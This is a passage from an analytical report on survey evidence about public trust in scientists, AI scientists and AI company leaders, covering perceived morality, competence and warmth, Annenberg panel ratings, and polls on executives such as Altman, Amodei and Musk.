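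The regression does not explain the gap in trust between psychologists and computer scientists. Psychologists also seemed more moral than computer scientists, by 0.32 points, and a little more assertive. They were behind only in competence, by 0.50 points. If we multiply each difference by the strength of its link with trust, and assume that answers on all the scales vary by about the same amount, we would expect psychologists to be trusted roughly 0.17 points more than computer scientists, but they were trusted 0.16 points less.

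The regression compares people who rated the same occupation. Before running it, Gligorić and colleagues subtracted each occupation's average from its ratings, which removed the differences between occupations. The result can therefore explain why one person trusts psychologists more than another does, but not why people in general trust psychologists less than computer scientists. That gap may depend on something nearly everybody agrees on about psychology, for instance that its findings are less certain than those of computer science.

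Perceived competence and friendliness can be positively correlated within an occupation but negatively correlated between occupations. Among people who rated the same occupation in 2024, those who thought it more competent also tended to think it friendlier, with a correlation of .42. But in the 2022 British study, the fields that seemed more competent tended to seem less friendly, with a correlation of −.47 across occupations. Using the first correlation to guess whether the public sees physicists or zoologists as friendlier would therefore give the wrong answer.

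The paper's table of averages allows a direct comparison between fields. Across the 45 occupations, average trust correlates about .91 with average morality, .75 with competence and .33 with friendliness. Political scientists and economists raise these figures because people rated both unusually low on morality and trust. Without them, the correlations are about .73, .66 and .10. Morality and competence are therefore also correlated with trust across fields, but morality's lead over competence is small when those two occupations are excluded.

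The figure for friendliness is low partly because friendly fields, such as psychology, tend to seem less competent. Marine biologists are a fairer comparison with computer scientists, since people rated the two almost equally competent (6.21 and 6.26). Marine biologists seemed far friendlier, at 5.81, and people trusted them about half a point more. But they also seemed more moral, by 0.64 points, so we can't tell from this comparison whether friendliness or morality made the difference.

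Higher trust also did not always bring more influence. Zoologists were the friendliest of all the occupations and among the most trusted, yet they received only 21.7 points of influence. Data scientists were among the least friendly and slightly below average on trust, but they received 32.0, more than any other occupation except medical researchers, epidemiologists and environmental scientists. The task did not name the problem, and people presumably imagined something like a pandemic or climate change, where a zoologist's expertise would not help much. Relevant knowledge seems to have mattered more than friendliness, which is encouraging for computer scientists who want to warn people about AI.

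### Does friendliness really matter so little?

Friendliness was moderately related to trust, despite its small coefficient. On its own, it correlated .43 with trust, well below morality's .64. The link shrank to .08 only when the analysis held the other judgements constant, because people who find a scientist friendly usually find the scientist moral too (the two judgements correlated at .64).

The small coefficient for friendliness has at least two possible explanations. Friendliness may have almost no effect on trust and merely tend to accompany morality. Or it may make a scientist seem more moral, which leads people to trust the scientist. A regression that holds morality constant would give a small coefficient in either case, because it excludes any effect friendliness has through morality. If the second explanation is right, a computer scientist who came across as kinder could gain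 quite a lot of trust.

The data are also correlational, so trust may shape people's view of a scientist's character instead of resulting from it. Gligorić and colleagues accept that experiments are needed to settle which judgement causes trust.

For *‘Follow the science’* (2024), Seyd, Hamm and colleagues ran an experiment in February 2022 as part of a survey of about 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Half of the sample saw pairs of imaginary scientists advising the government on COVID-19, and chose which they would trust more to provide reliable information. The scientists differed at random in eight ways, including the quality of their work, how concerned they were with ordinary people's lives, how often they admitted that the evidence didn't support their earlier claims, and whether they were in touch with everyday life.

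Quality of work had the largest effect, changing a scientist's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, compared with 14 for being in touch with everyday life. Competence mattered most in this experiment, but in the 2024 ratings it came a distant second to morality.

The difference in method may explain much of this. Nearly everyone thinks scientists are competent, so in a survey, differences in perceived competence can explain little of why some people trust them more than others. An experimenter can invent a scientist whose work is poor, so an experiment can measure the full effect of competence. The questions also differed. Asking "How much do you trust" a kind of scientist leaves open what they are being trusted to do, while Seyd and colleagues asked about reliable information on a specific danger. The second question is closer to what people have to decide when they hear a warning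 about AI, so the 2024 study doesn't establish that competence is secondary there.

The experiment also gives some reason to think that softer qualities matter. Being "in touch" with people like oneself had about half the effect of competence, and it is closer to friendliness than to honesty or skill, though not quite the same as friendliness.

### Contested subjects

Perceived competence predicted trust to about the same degree in all 45 occupations, but the link between perceived morality and trust varied. It averaged .44, and a typical occupation differed from this by about .09. The link was strongest for scientists who work on disputed subjects, such as climatologists, political scientists and economists. It was stronger for pharmacologists than for geographers, about whom few people have strong feelings.

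Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to scientists' morals when the science is politically divisive, raises moral questions or affects their own lives. This seems plausible, but they came up with the explanation after seeing which occupations stood out. Morality also mattered about equally for every occupation in the influence task, so the effect may have more to do with what people say about trust than with whose advice they would take.

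AI catastrophe could easily become a contested subject in this sense, since it raises moral questions and would affect everybody. If it did, the pattern suggests that perceived honesty would matter more to trust in AI scientists than it did to trust in computer scientists in early 2023, while perceived competence would matter about as much as before. Computer scientists' morality score, near the bottom of the 45, would then reduce trust in them more than their friendliness score would.

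Scientists who warn about a contested subject often campaign on it too. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how this affects their credibility. In the first, 491 Americans saw profiles of two climate researchers, one who gave public lectures and talked to the media and one who went to rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants rated the campaigner slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65) and more hypocritical, but no less moral or friendly, and they agreed with both researchers equally. In the second study, 636 people rated a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience lower on competence and several other qualities than one who only taught and did research, and they also trusted that scientist's field less. The differences were small in both studies.

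A bigger problem is that people with different politics may see the same scientist quite differently. In *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists*, Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte (2024) asked 199 Americans to read about scientists at a research institute. Half read that people often described the institute as liberal, and half that people often described it as conservative. The more conservative participants were, the less they trusted scientists at the "liberal" institute and the more they trusted those at the "conservative" one. Ratings of the scientists' expertise and morality both followed this pattern, though it was somewhat stronger for morality.

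In a German sample of 325 people, Altenmüller and colleagues found that the same kind of political match was associated with people's intentions. Conservatives were less willing to wear masks or get vaccinated in a future pandemic if they thought COVID-19 scientists leaned left, and more willing if they thought the scientists leaned right. If people came to see warnings about AI as one party's cause, the scientists who gave them could gain trust on one side and lose it on the other, and their average ratings might hardly change.

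## National surveys about AI scientists

The people who rated computer scientists in or before early 2023 thought they were unfriendly but only slightly less moral than other scientists. Americans who rated AI scientists a year or two later had more serious doubts, mainly about trustworthiness. The best evidence comes from a panel of American adults that the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveys several times a year. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared the panel's opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general.

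### The Annenberg panel

The panel is a random sample of US adults, weighted to match the population. Its members rated climate scientists in a November 2023 survey of 1,538 people. They rated AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and February 2025 (1,716). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) reports that in the 2024 survey, half the sample (779 people) rated "scientists working on artificial intelligence" and the other half rated "scientists".

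Each group answered the 13 questions of the Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation (FASS) scale. The questions cover five factors: whether scientists seem credible, prudent and unbiased, whether they correct their errors, and whether their work benefits people. Some of the questions come close to measuring warmth and competence, though the scale was not designed to. One is directly about whether the scientists are competent. Several others concern morality, such as whether the scientists are trustworthy, take responsibility for mistakes or cut corners to get grants. "Share my values" and "feel superior to others" relate loosely to warmth, but no question is about whether AI scientists are friendly.

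The credibility factor averages "competent", "trustworthy" and "share my values", so it mixes competence with warmth. The separate questions are more useful here, and these are their averages for February 2025, on a scale from 1 to 5. Walter and colleagues reversed the scores for unflattering statements, so a higher number is always more favourable.

| What respondents judged | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
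|---|---|---|---|
| Are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Have benefited people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Don't create unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Have benefited the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 0.50 |
| Give the public unbiased conclusions | 2.79 | 3.24 | 0.45 |
| Overcome human and political biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 0.42 |
| Are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
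| Catch mistakes through peer review | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 |
| Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 |
| Don't cut corners to get grants and publish | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 |
| Act to prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| Don't feel superior to others | 2.70 | 2.75 | 0.05 |

The gap in trustworthiness is the largest of the 13 and a little more than twice the gap in competence. People think AI scientists are fairly competent, though less so than other scientists, but are evenly divided on whether they can be trusted. This doubt about trustworthiness is more damaging than the unfriendliness people saw in computer scientists, because trust was much more closely linked to morality than to friendliness.

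Respondents rated AI scientists as only slightly more arrogant than other scientists and only slightly worse at preventing fraud. These differences, at the bottom of the table, are just 0.05 or 0.06 and could easily be due to chance. The large gaps are for values, benefits, bias and side effects. People seem to have more doubts about whose interests AI scientists serve than about how they behave at work. That would fit the stereotype content model, in which a group seems cold when other people expect to lose from its success.

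However, the question about cutting corners mentions only grants and publications, which tempt academics. Respondents who suspected AI researchers of chasing share options or rushing to beat a rival company had no question where they could say so. The small gap of 0.11 is therefore weak evidence that people think AI scientists are no more self-interested than others.

### Distrust and indecision

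An average of 2.97 could mean that nearly everyone is lukewarm or that the public is split. The Annenberg Public Policy Center published the full answers for the earlier surveys, and they show some of both:

| | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scientists are competent | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Scientists are competent | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| AI scientists are trustworthy | 28% | 45% | 27% |
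| Scientists are trustworthy | 59% | 27% | 13% |
| AI scientists share my values | 15% | 51% | 35% |
| Scientists share my values | 36% | 45% | 19% |

Most of the difference in perceived competence between AI scientists and other scientists comes from people who were undecided. Indecision also accounts for more than half of the difference in trustworthiness, but the share who disagreed that the scientists were trustworthy was about twice as high for AI scientists (27%) as for other scientists (13%). About a quarter of Americans therefore distrusted AI scientists in early 2024, and a much larger group was undecided. Good or bad experiences with AI, or with the people who speak about it, could presumably still sway many of them.

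In a separate question, the whole sample rated how far they trusted various groups "to act in the best interest of people like you", which is close to a direct question about intentions. Only 12% had a lot or a great deal of trust in AI scientists, compared with 36% for scientists in general and 41% for medical scientists. Including those with "a moderate amount" of trust, the figure for AI scientists was 46%, between business leaders (37%) and journalists (52%) and well below scientists in general (72%).

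Walter and colleagues found no significant change in the overall ratings of AI scientists between February 2024 and February 2025, although more people had started using AI. They take this as a sign that the negative opinions are not just a passing panic about a new technology, though one year is a short time to judge that.

### Politics

Liberals rated all three kinds of scientist more favourably than conservatives did, but the difference was small for AI scientists. It was 0.28 points on the five-point scale in 2025, down from 0.48 in 2024. The difference was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists, whom the panel rated in 2023.

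Walter and colleagues also found that ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in people's ratings for climate scientists, 17% for scientists in general in 2025, and 2% for AI scientists. Adding people's news habits raised the figure to 7% for AI scientists and 38% for scientists in general. A liberal who watches centrist news and a conservative who watches Fox News would differ a good deal in how they rate scientists in general, but not much in how they rate AI scientists.

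This could help anyone who wants to warn the whole public, since neither side has yet embraced or rejected AI scientists. It may also reflect weakly held opinions. If many respondents have never thought about AI scientists, their answers will be partly arbitrary, and nothing will predict them well.

The February 2025 figures appear to be the latest for AI scientists. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated the 13 questions in February 2026, it asked half the sample about vaccine scientists and the other half about scientists in general. In that survey, 32% had a lot or a great deal of trust in scientists in general, slightly fewer than in 2024. It is therefore unknown whether AI scientists have become a partisan subject since early 2025, and the nearest evidence is about AI itself.

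Democrats and Republicans agree more about the danger of AI than about what to do about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. But 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 58% of Republicans. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025, which found almost no difference between the parties in how risky people thought AI was for society. Eom and colleagues add that the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. If warnings about AI become partisan, the parties might therefore split over the people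 giving them before they split over the risk.

### Professors and company staff

"Scientists working on artificial intelligence" could mean a professor who studies how children learn from chatbots or an engineer who trains the largest models at OpenAI. The Annenberg questions did not mention an employer, so each respondent had to imagine one.

Most people who publish AI research work outside companies. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, in the summer of 2024, and found that 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. Only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and company researchers who don't publish could not be invited, so the true share in industry may well be higher. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe AI research as rapidly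 moving into private hands. Respondents to national surveys who know AI mainly as a product probably imagine company staff more often than such staff appear in this sample.

The survey also shows that the typical AI scientist does not warn of catastrophe. When asked for their biggest worry about AI, only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence, 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values, and 11% named deliberate misuse. Others could still believe there is a serious risk of catastrophe, since the question asked only for their biggest worry. But 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Members of the public who dislike "AI scientists" may mostly be thinking of enthusiasts, and might rate a scientist who publicly disagrees with those enthusiasts quite differently.

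A scientist's employer probably matters too. Students in Amsterdam rated drug-industry scientists as much less moral than university scientists but almost as competent. If people feel the same way about AI scientists, the average trustworthiness score of 2.97 combines a better score for professors with a worse one for company researchers. The Annenberg data can't confirm this, but a survey about AI safety partly supports it.

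### Whom people trust for guidance on AI safety

The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The firm asked them whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. The leading choices were AI researchers at universities, international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, while one in five people trusted nobody (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

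The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a combined figure of 69% for trust in the two kinds of researcher and international bodies. This presumably includes people who trust international bodies but not researchers, so trust in researchers alone must be somewhat lower. AI companies and their leaders scored well below these groups.

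The institute has an interest in the result, since it is itself a non-profit that gives guidance on AI safety. Earlier questions in the interview may also have made respondents warier of companies. Respondents had already read that critics warn of extreme risks from superhuman AI, and had rated human extinction as a reason not to build it, though they had also read about enormous possible benefits.

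GovAI (2019), a research group that studies AI policy, had already found that Americans put the most trust in universities and the US military to build AI.

Bryson Gillette also gave respondents a 16-question test on what AI can already do. The lowest-scoring 15% trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers and "AI company executives and engineers" about equally. The highest-scoring 24% favoured university researchers, and 26% of that group trusted no one. Company staff may therefore be at a disadvantage mainly with people who follow AI, who are also the most likely to hear a warning.

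People probably prefer professors because they think professors have less to gain, rather than for their inside knowledge, since company researchers have usually worked with more advanced models. This would match the ratings of drug-industry scientists, but it is an inference, because respondents in this survey did not rate researchers' honesty and skill separately.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, which included a question about the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. Of those surveyed, 43% thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public, 15% thought both motives counted equally, and 33% weren't sure. People could easily suspect self-interest in a company researcher who says that AI may kill everyone, especially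 if the proposed remedy is a rule that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

People don't seem to object to company money as such. In the University of Wisconsin survey, 52% supported industry funding for AI research and 47% supported federal funding. They may simply prefer that companies pay instead of taxpayers. People can support a company funding research and still doubt what its employees say about safety.

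### What the low score on unintended consequences means

AI scientists' lowest score in both years was for unintended consequences. In February 2024, 59% agreed that their work "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones", and only 9% disagreed. For science in general, 37% agreed and 23% disagreed. Walter and colleagues identify this question as the main reason for AI scientists' poor overall rating.

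The score may mean that people see AI scientists as reckless, and so as poor judges of danger, which would be bad news for someone who wants to warn the public. Or it may mean that people already accept that AI is dangerous, which would be good news because a warning would only confirm what they think. A scientist who expects a catastrophe would presumably agree with the statement too.

There is good evidence that much of the public already sees AI as dangerous. When Eom and colleagues asked about the use of AI in science and technology, without mentioning AI scientists, 69.5% of respondents expected harmful unintended consequences. Because people answer similarly when the question isn't about scientists' character, the Annenberg item probably measures their view of the technology at least as much as their view of the scientists. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*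 (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In one, by Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. People can expect AI to bring new problems, and even tell a pollster they are concerned about survival, without believing that AI systems might take over within a few years.

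AI scientists scored only slightly worse than other scientists on the other two questions about prudence, which covered cutting corners and feeling superior. This is further evidence against the public seeing them as reckless, since they should then have scored much worse on cutting corners, and perhaps on feeling superior. However, the wording about grants may hide some suspicion of company staff.

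People also find AI scientists much less trustworthy, which would be hard to explain if the public had merely accepted that AI is dangerous. Fear of the technology seems to have affected their opinion of the people who make it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact trusted no one for guidance on AI safety, compared with 20% of everyone. So the people who most readily accept the danger are more likely than others to distrust everyone who speaks about it. It is possible, though, that they took "guidance" to mean reassurance and would be less suspicious of a warning.

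Both explanations could be true of the same person. People may believe an engineer who admits that his bridge is unsafe and still not want him to build another. In a loosely similar result, Walter and colleagues found that respondents who thought AI scientists imprudent were less willing to support federal funding for AI research, even when the analysis held constant how credible they found the scientists. This suggests that people can worry about what AI scientists produce without judging the scientists incompetent or dishonest.

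The Annenberg data are public, so a researcher could check whether the respondents who worried most about unintended consequences also found AI scientists least trustworthy. If the two answers are barely related, the worry probably doesn't reduce trust in the scientists. A strong relation would be less informative, because a general dislike of AI could cause both the worry and the distrust.

A better test would be to ask the same people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, how honest and careful they think AI scientists are, and whether they would believe an AI scientist who warned of one. If seeming reckless makes AI scientists less credible, then among people who think a catastrophe equally likely, those who see AI scientists as reckless should believe the warning less. The survey would also need to specify the scientist's employer and whether the scientist builds AI systems or campaigns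 against them, since people may distrust scientists who build AI but believe those who campaign against it.

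## Ratings and polls of technology entrepreneurs and chief executives

Some people who warn about AI run the companies that build it. News reports may call the same person a founder, an entrepreneur or a chief executive, and Americans seem to think much better of entrepreneurs than of chief executives.

### Two kinds of rich people

The closest to a direct measure is a study of stereotypes about the rich. Earlier surveys had found that rich people seem competent but cold. Wu, Bai and Fiske (2018), in *Admired Rich or Resented Rich?*, examined whether this was true of every kind of rich person. They asked 32 Americans to list kinds of rich people and kept the 17 kinds that at least 15% mentioned. More than half named chief executives, about a fifth named technology workers, and about a fifth named entrepreneurs.

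Another 86 Americans, from a website where people do small tasks for pay, then each rated about half of these groups from 1 to 5. The warmth words were "friendly", "sincere" and "warm", so the score mostly concerns friendliness, with some honesty mixed in. A cluster analysis gave three clusters:

| Kinds of rich people | Competence | Warmth | Admiration | Envy | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
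| Entrepreneurs, technology workers, doctors, athletes, actors, musicians, men | 3.84 | 3.12 | 3.40 | 3.22 | 2.00 |
| Chief executives, businessmen, bankers, stockbrokers, lawyers, oil tycoons, "old money" | 3.43 | 2.11 | 2.20 | 3.25 | 3.30 |
| Politicians, celebrities, "young money" | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.32 | 3.46 | 3.35 |

The cluster that included entrepreneurs scored just above the middle of the scale for warmth, and the one that included chief executives scored one point lower. The two clusters differed much less in competence. These are averages for whole clusters, so entrepreneurs may have scored somewhat differently from the doctors and actors in their cluster.

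The difference between the two clusters shows up in contempt. Both drew about the same envy, so resentment of wealth alone doesn't explain it. In the 2002 surveys, groups that seemed competent but cold drew more admiration than contempt, but the reverse was true of chief executives and bankers, which Wu and colleagues had not expected. Raters also thought people would be more inclined to fight or attack the groups that drew more contempt, an inclination that envy did not predict.

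Wu and colleagues suggest that people may think entrepreneurs earned their money in harmless ways and chief executives got theirs by exploiting others. They did not ask raters how each group had become rich, but the answers about competition are consistent with this. Across the 17 groups, the correlation between perceived competition and warmth was −.91, much stronger than in the 2002 surveys. Status had predicted competence almost perfectly in 2002 but was hardly related to it here, probably because all the groups were rich and so had high status. The −.91 is less precise than it looks because it is based on only 17 groups, and the correlation within individual raters' answers was −.44.

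The study also included 142 Chinese raters, mostly students, who rated 18 groups of rich people in China. They put chief executives in the same cluster as entrepreneurs and technology workers, with averages of 3.90 for competence and 3.12 for warmth, the highest of any cluster. The coldest groups were the children of rich people and of government officials, who averaged 1.99 for warmth. Perceived competition went with lower warmth in China too, with a correlation of −.86. So running a company does not make a person seem cold everywhere, and the American dislike of chief executives may depend on what Americans think they do.

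People may also think better of the rich than they admit. In another study, 90 Americans and 106 Chinese people sorted words as fast as they could by pressing keys. If people sort faster when two ideas share a key, researchers infer that they associate those ideas. On this test, both samples associated good qualities more with the rich than with the middle class (in China, the working class), although they gave less flattering answers when asked directly. But associating wealth with good qualities doesn't necessarily mean trusting what a rich person says.

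These results deserve only limited weight because each group was rated by only about 45 Americans, who answered years before ChatGPT came out and were thinking of rich people in particular. As in 2002, the raters may also have been reporting society's view of each group rather than their own. The labels also overlap. A young, rich founder of an AI company could count as an entrepreneur, a technology worker, a chief executive or "young money", which would put him in any of the three clusters.

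No published study seems to have measured how warm and competent people think the founders of AI companies are. The more recent evidence comes from opinion polls, which measure trust or general favourability.

### Trust in technology leaders as a group

In November 2026, the Pew Research Center asked Americans how much confidence they had in various groups to act in the public's best interests. 33% had confidence in technology leaders, less than half the share that had confidence in scientists in 2023 (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*).

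*One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) gives the full answers from 1,754 adults. Only 4% had a great deal of confidence in technology leaders and 29% had a fair amount, while 45% had little and 22% had none. The combined share with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence was 52% for journalists, 56% for religious leaders and about 75% for the military. Technology leaders, at 33%, were effectively level with elected officials, at 32%, although Ludwig describes the figure for technology leaders as lower than for the other groups.

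The question seems to have had no neutral answer, and almost nobody skipped it. Some of the 45% who expressed little confidence may therefore have no strong view, like the many who chose "neither" when they rated AI scientists.

The polling firm Morning Consult asked more specifically about American AI companies in May 2026. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, gives the share of 1,048 adults who agreed with each of 32 statements, including these:

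| Statement about AI companies | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Their products threaten people's jobs | 38% |
| They dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks | 33% |
| They put profit before the public good | 31% |
| The people who run them are not trustworthy | 28% |
| They are innovative and their technology is impressive | 24% |
| There is a real risk their products will end human civilisation | 20% |
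| They sincerely want to limit the harm their products may do | 13% |
| They are upfront about limitations and risks | 13% |
| Their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy | 12% |

The statement about credible leaders got the least agreement of all 32. Even the most popular statement got only 39%, so respondents evidently agreed with just a few, and at least 60% took no position on whether the leaders are trustworthy. The 88% who didn't agree with the statement about credible leaders therefore don't all think the leaders dishonest.

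Only 24% of respondents called the companies innovative, and half as many called their leaders trustworthy. This gap is roughly what one would expect of a group that seems competent but cold. But it is weak evidence that people see the leaders as competent, because few respondents chose "innovative" and the statement was about the companies' technology. The third of respondents who think AI companies play down the risks might be surprised to hear a chief executive warn of catastrophe.

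Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, seems to agree that the problem is mainly perceived intentions. In a post that Common Dreams (2026) quotes, he called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over". He said this suspicion goes back decades and extends to governments and other companies. The Pew survey is consistent with this wider suspicion, since business leaders in general got 38%, only slightly more than technology leaders.

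### Polls of named executives

Polls about individuals give very different results depending on whether respondents can say they don't know who someone is. In April 2026, the polling firm Verasight gave 2,000 American adults that option when it asked how favourably they viewed several technology executives. The titles of the published results summarise them fairly: *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026).

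| Executive | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither | Not familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX, X) | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 18% | 28% | 24% | 31% |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia, which makes AI chips) | 18% | 12% | 25% | 45% |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 12% | 13% | 24% | 50% |

Only about a quarter of Americans had an opinion of Amodei, and they were split almost evenly. Opinions of Altman were more negative than positive, but more than half of the sample had no opinion of him. Huang was the only one of the four whom more people viewed favourably than unfavourably. People who know of an AI executive therefore don't automatically dislike him.

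A poll four months later looks far worse for all of them. CNBC, a business news channel, and the polling firm Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and listed nine executives. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, with 35%, according to TechSpot. Altman got 31%, Musk 30%, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta 29%, Sundar Pichai of Google 26% and Amodei 24%. Peter Thiel, chairman of the data company Palantir, and Alex Karp, its chief executive, came last with 21% and 19%.

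In the coverage, *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) called the executives "deeply loathed", and *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) treated the answers about Amodei as plain distrust. But the reported shares for "trust" and "don't trust" add up to 100% for each executive, with no separate share for people who had never heard of him. If those people had to answer, they would probably have chosen "don't trust", because few people would vouch for a stranger's conduct with a powerful technology, even if they didn't suspect him of anything.

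Suppose that half of these young adults had not heard of Amodei, as in Verasight's sample, and that everyone in that half answered "don't trust". Then 24% of the whole sample would have heard of him and trusted him, and 26% would have heard of him and not trusted him, which is nearly the same even split as in the April poll. The real numbers surely differ, since young people may know more or less about AI companies than older people do, but the 76% who didn't choose "trust" could easily include more people who hadn't heard of him than people who had and distrusted him.

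Fame may also explain why Altman and Musk got more trust than Huang and Amodei, even though Huang and Amodei had the better balance of favourable and unfavourable opinions in April. More people may have known enough about Altman and Musk to choose "trust". This explanation is tentative because the comparison involves only four people and two different age groups.

Musk's result needs a different explanation, because nearly everyone knows who he is. If young people know him as well as other adults do, most of the 70% who don't trust him on AI must have an opinion of him. The question still doesn't separate warmth from competence. Someone might doubt that Musk would act responsibly because they think he has bad intentions, think he is careless, or dislike his politics.

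### Favourability and politics

Favourability ratings measure overall opinion, so two people can get the same poor rating for different reasons. *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,086 adults from early 2025, when Musk was working for the Trump administration on cutting federal spending. It found that 54% viewed Musk unfavourably and 42% favourably, while about two-thirds viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably. Republicans largely liked Musk and Democrats largely disliked him, but majorities of both parties disliked Zuckerberg.

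Views of Musk therefore depend largely on people's politics, so his average rating is a poor guide to how the public sees technology executives. It is also a poor guide to how competent people think he is, because a Democrat can dislike Musk intensely and still think him a gifted engineer, and a favourability poll would record only the dislike. Zuckerberg's rating depends less on party, so it may be better evidence of a general distrust, though it presumably also depends a good deal on people's experience of Facebook.

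Poll results may also depend on the wording and the organisation behind the poll. Tech Oversight (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published a poll in June 2025 in which 50% disapproved of Altman and, given his net score of −36, about 14% approved. In Verasight's poll ten months later, 28% had an unfavourable opinion of him. It would be surprising if so many people had warmed to him in that time. Tech Oversight asked about approval rather than favourability, and its poll may have given people with no opinion more encouragement to offer one. But the two polls differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

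### Company reputations

People who don't know an executive may still know his company. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks company reputations every year. Harris first asks Americans which companies stand out for the best and worst reputations, and uses their answers to list the 100 most visible companies. Other respondents then rate companies they are familiar with on six aspects of reputation, and Harris combines these ratings into one score. The Harris Poll (2026) collected the latest ratings in February and March 2026, from about 325 people per company.

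Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. Republicans scored OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, up from 1 point in 2024. The parties' scores for Anthropic differed by 1 point. Axios mentions that Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The refusal may have made the company look principled to people who would otherwise distrust it, but the published results don't give respondents' reasons.

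Anthropic's high rank reflects only the views of people familiar with the company, who probably include many who use its products and like them. When Morning Consult asked all adults in March and April 2026 whether they trusted Anthropic to do the right thing, 73% didn't know or had no opinion. The rank suggests that people familiar with an AI company can have a good opinion of it, but it doesn't show that most Americans do.

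The partisan gap also appears in trust in AI brands. Laughlin reports net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, averaged across ten AI brands. It fell among Democrats from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, but stayed near 18 among Republicans. Harris attributes Democrats' doubts largely to worries about lost jobs, economic disruption and the concentration of power in a few companies, and Republicans' trust partly to the administration's support for AI.

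The political difference was reversed for AI scientists, whom liberals rated slightly more favourably than conservatives did in February 2025. Opinions may have changed in the year between the surveys, or people may distinguish between scientists and companies. If they do, Democrats might be more receptive to an OpenAI researcher presented as a "scientist" than as a representative of the company, and the opposite might be true of Republicans.

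### "Entrepreneur" or "chief executive"?

The heads of AI companies seem to fit the stereotype of the chief executive better than the stereotype of the entrepreneur. In Pew's survey, Americans had 5 points less confidence in technology leaders than in business leaders generally, but they should have had more if they thought of technology leaders mainly as entrepreneurs. Pew asked the two questions of separate halves of its sample, but the difference is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

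The complaints about AI companies also resemble the reasons Wu and colleagues suggested for why chief executives seem cold. In 2018, an entrepreneur may have seemed fairly warm because people assumed that nobody else had lost by his success. In 2026, more than a third of Americans agreed that AI companies' products threaten people's jobs, and almost as many agreed that the companies put profit before the public good. A founder seen this way no longer has much of the entrepreneur's advantage in warmth.

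OpenAI's history may have helped erode that advantage. Its founders presented it as an alternative to Google DeepMind because they feared that one large company would monopolise advanced AI. A trial in 2026 made public the power struggles among its leaders, including Musk. Axios judged that the trial had confirmed a growing fear that money, power and personal rivalry drive the people building AI. This is a journalist's reading of public opinion, not backed by polls from before and after the trial.

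The evidence is much stronger for the "cold" half of the stereotype than for the "competent" half. None of these polls asked directly whether the heads of AI companies are good at their jobs. People who think an executive is reckless might also think he is less competent, which would place him closer to the politicians and celebrities in the 2018 study than to its bankers and lawyers.

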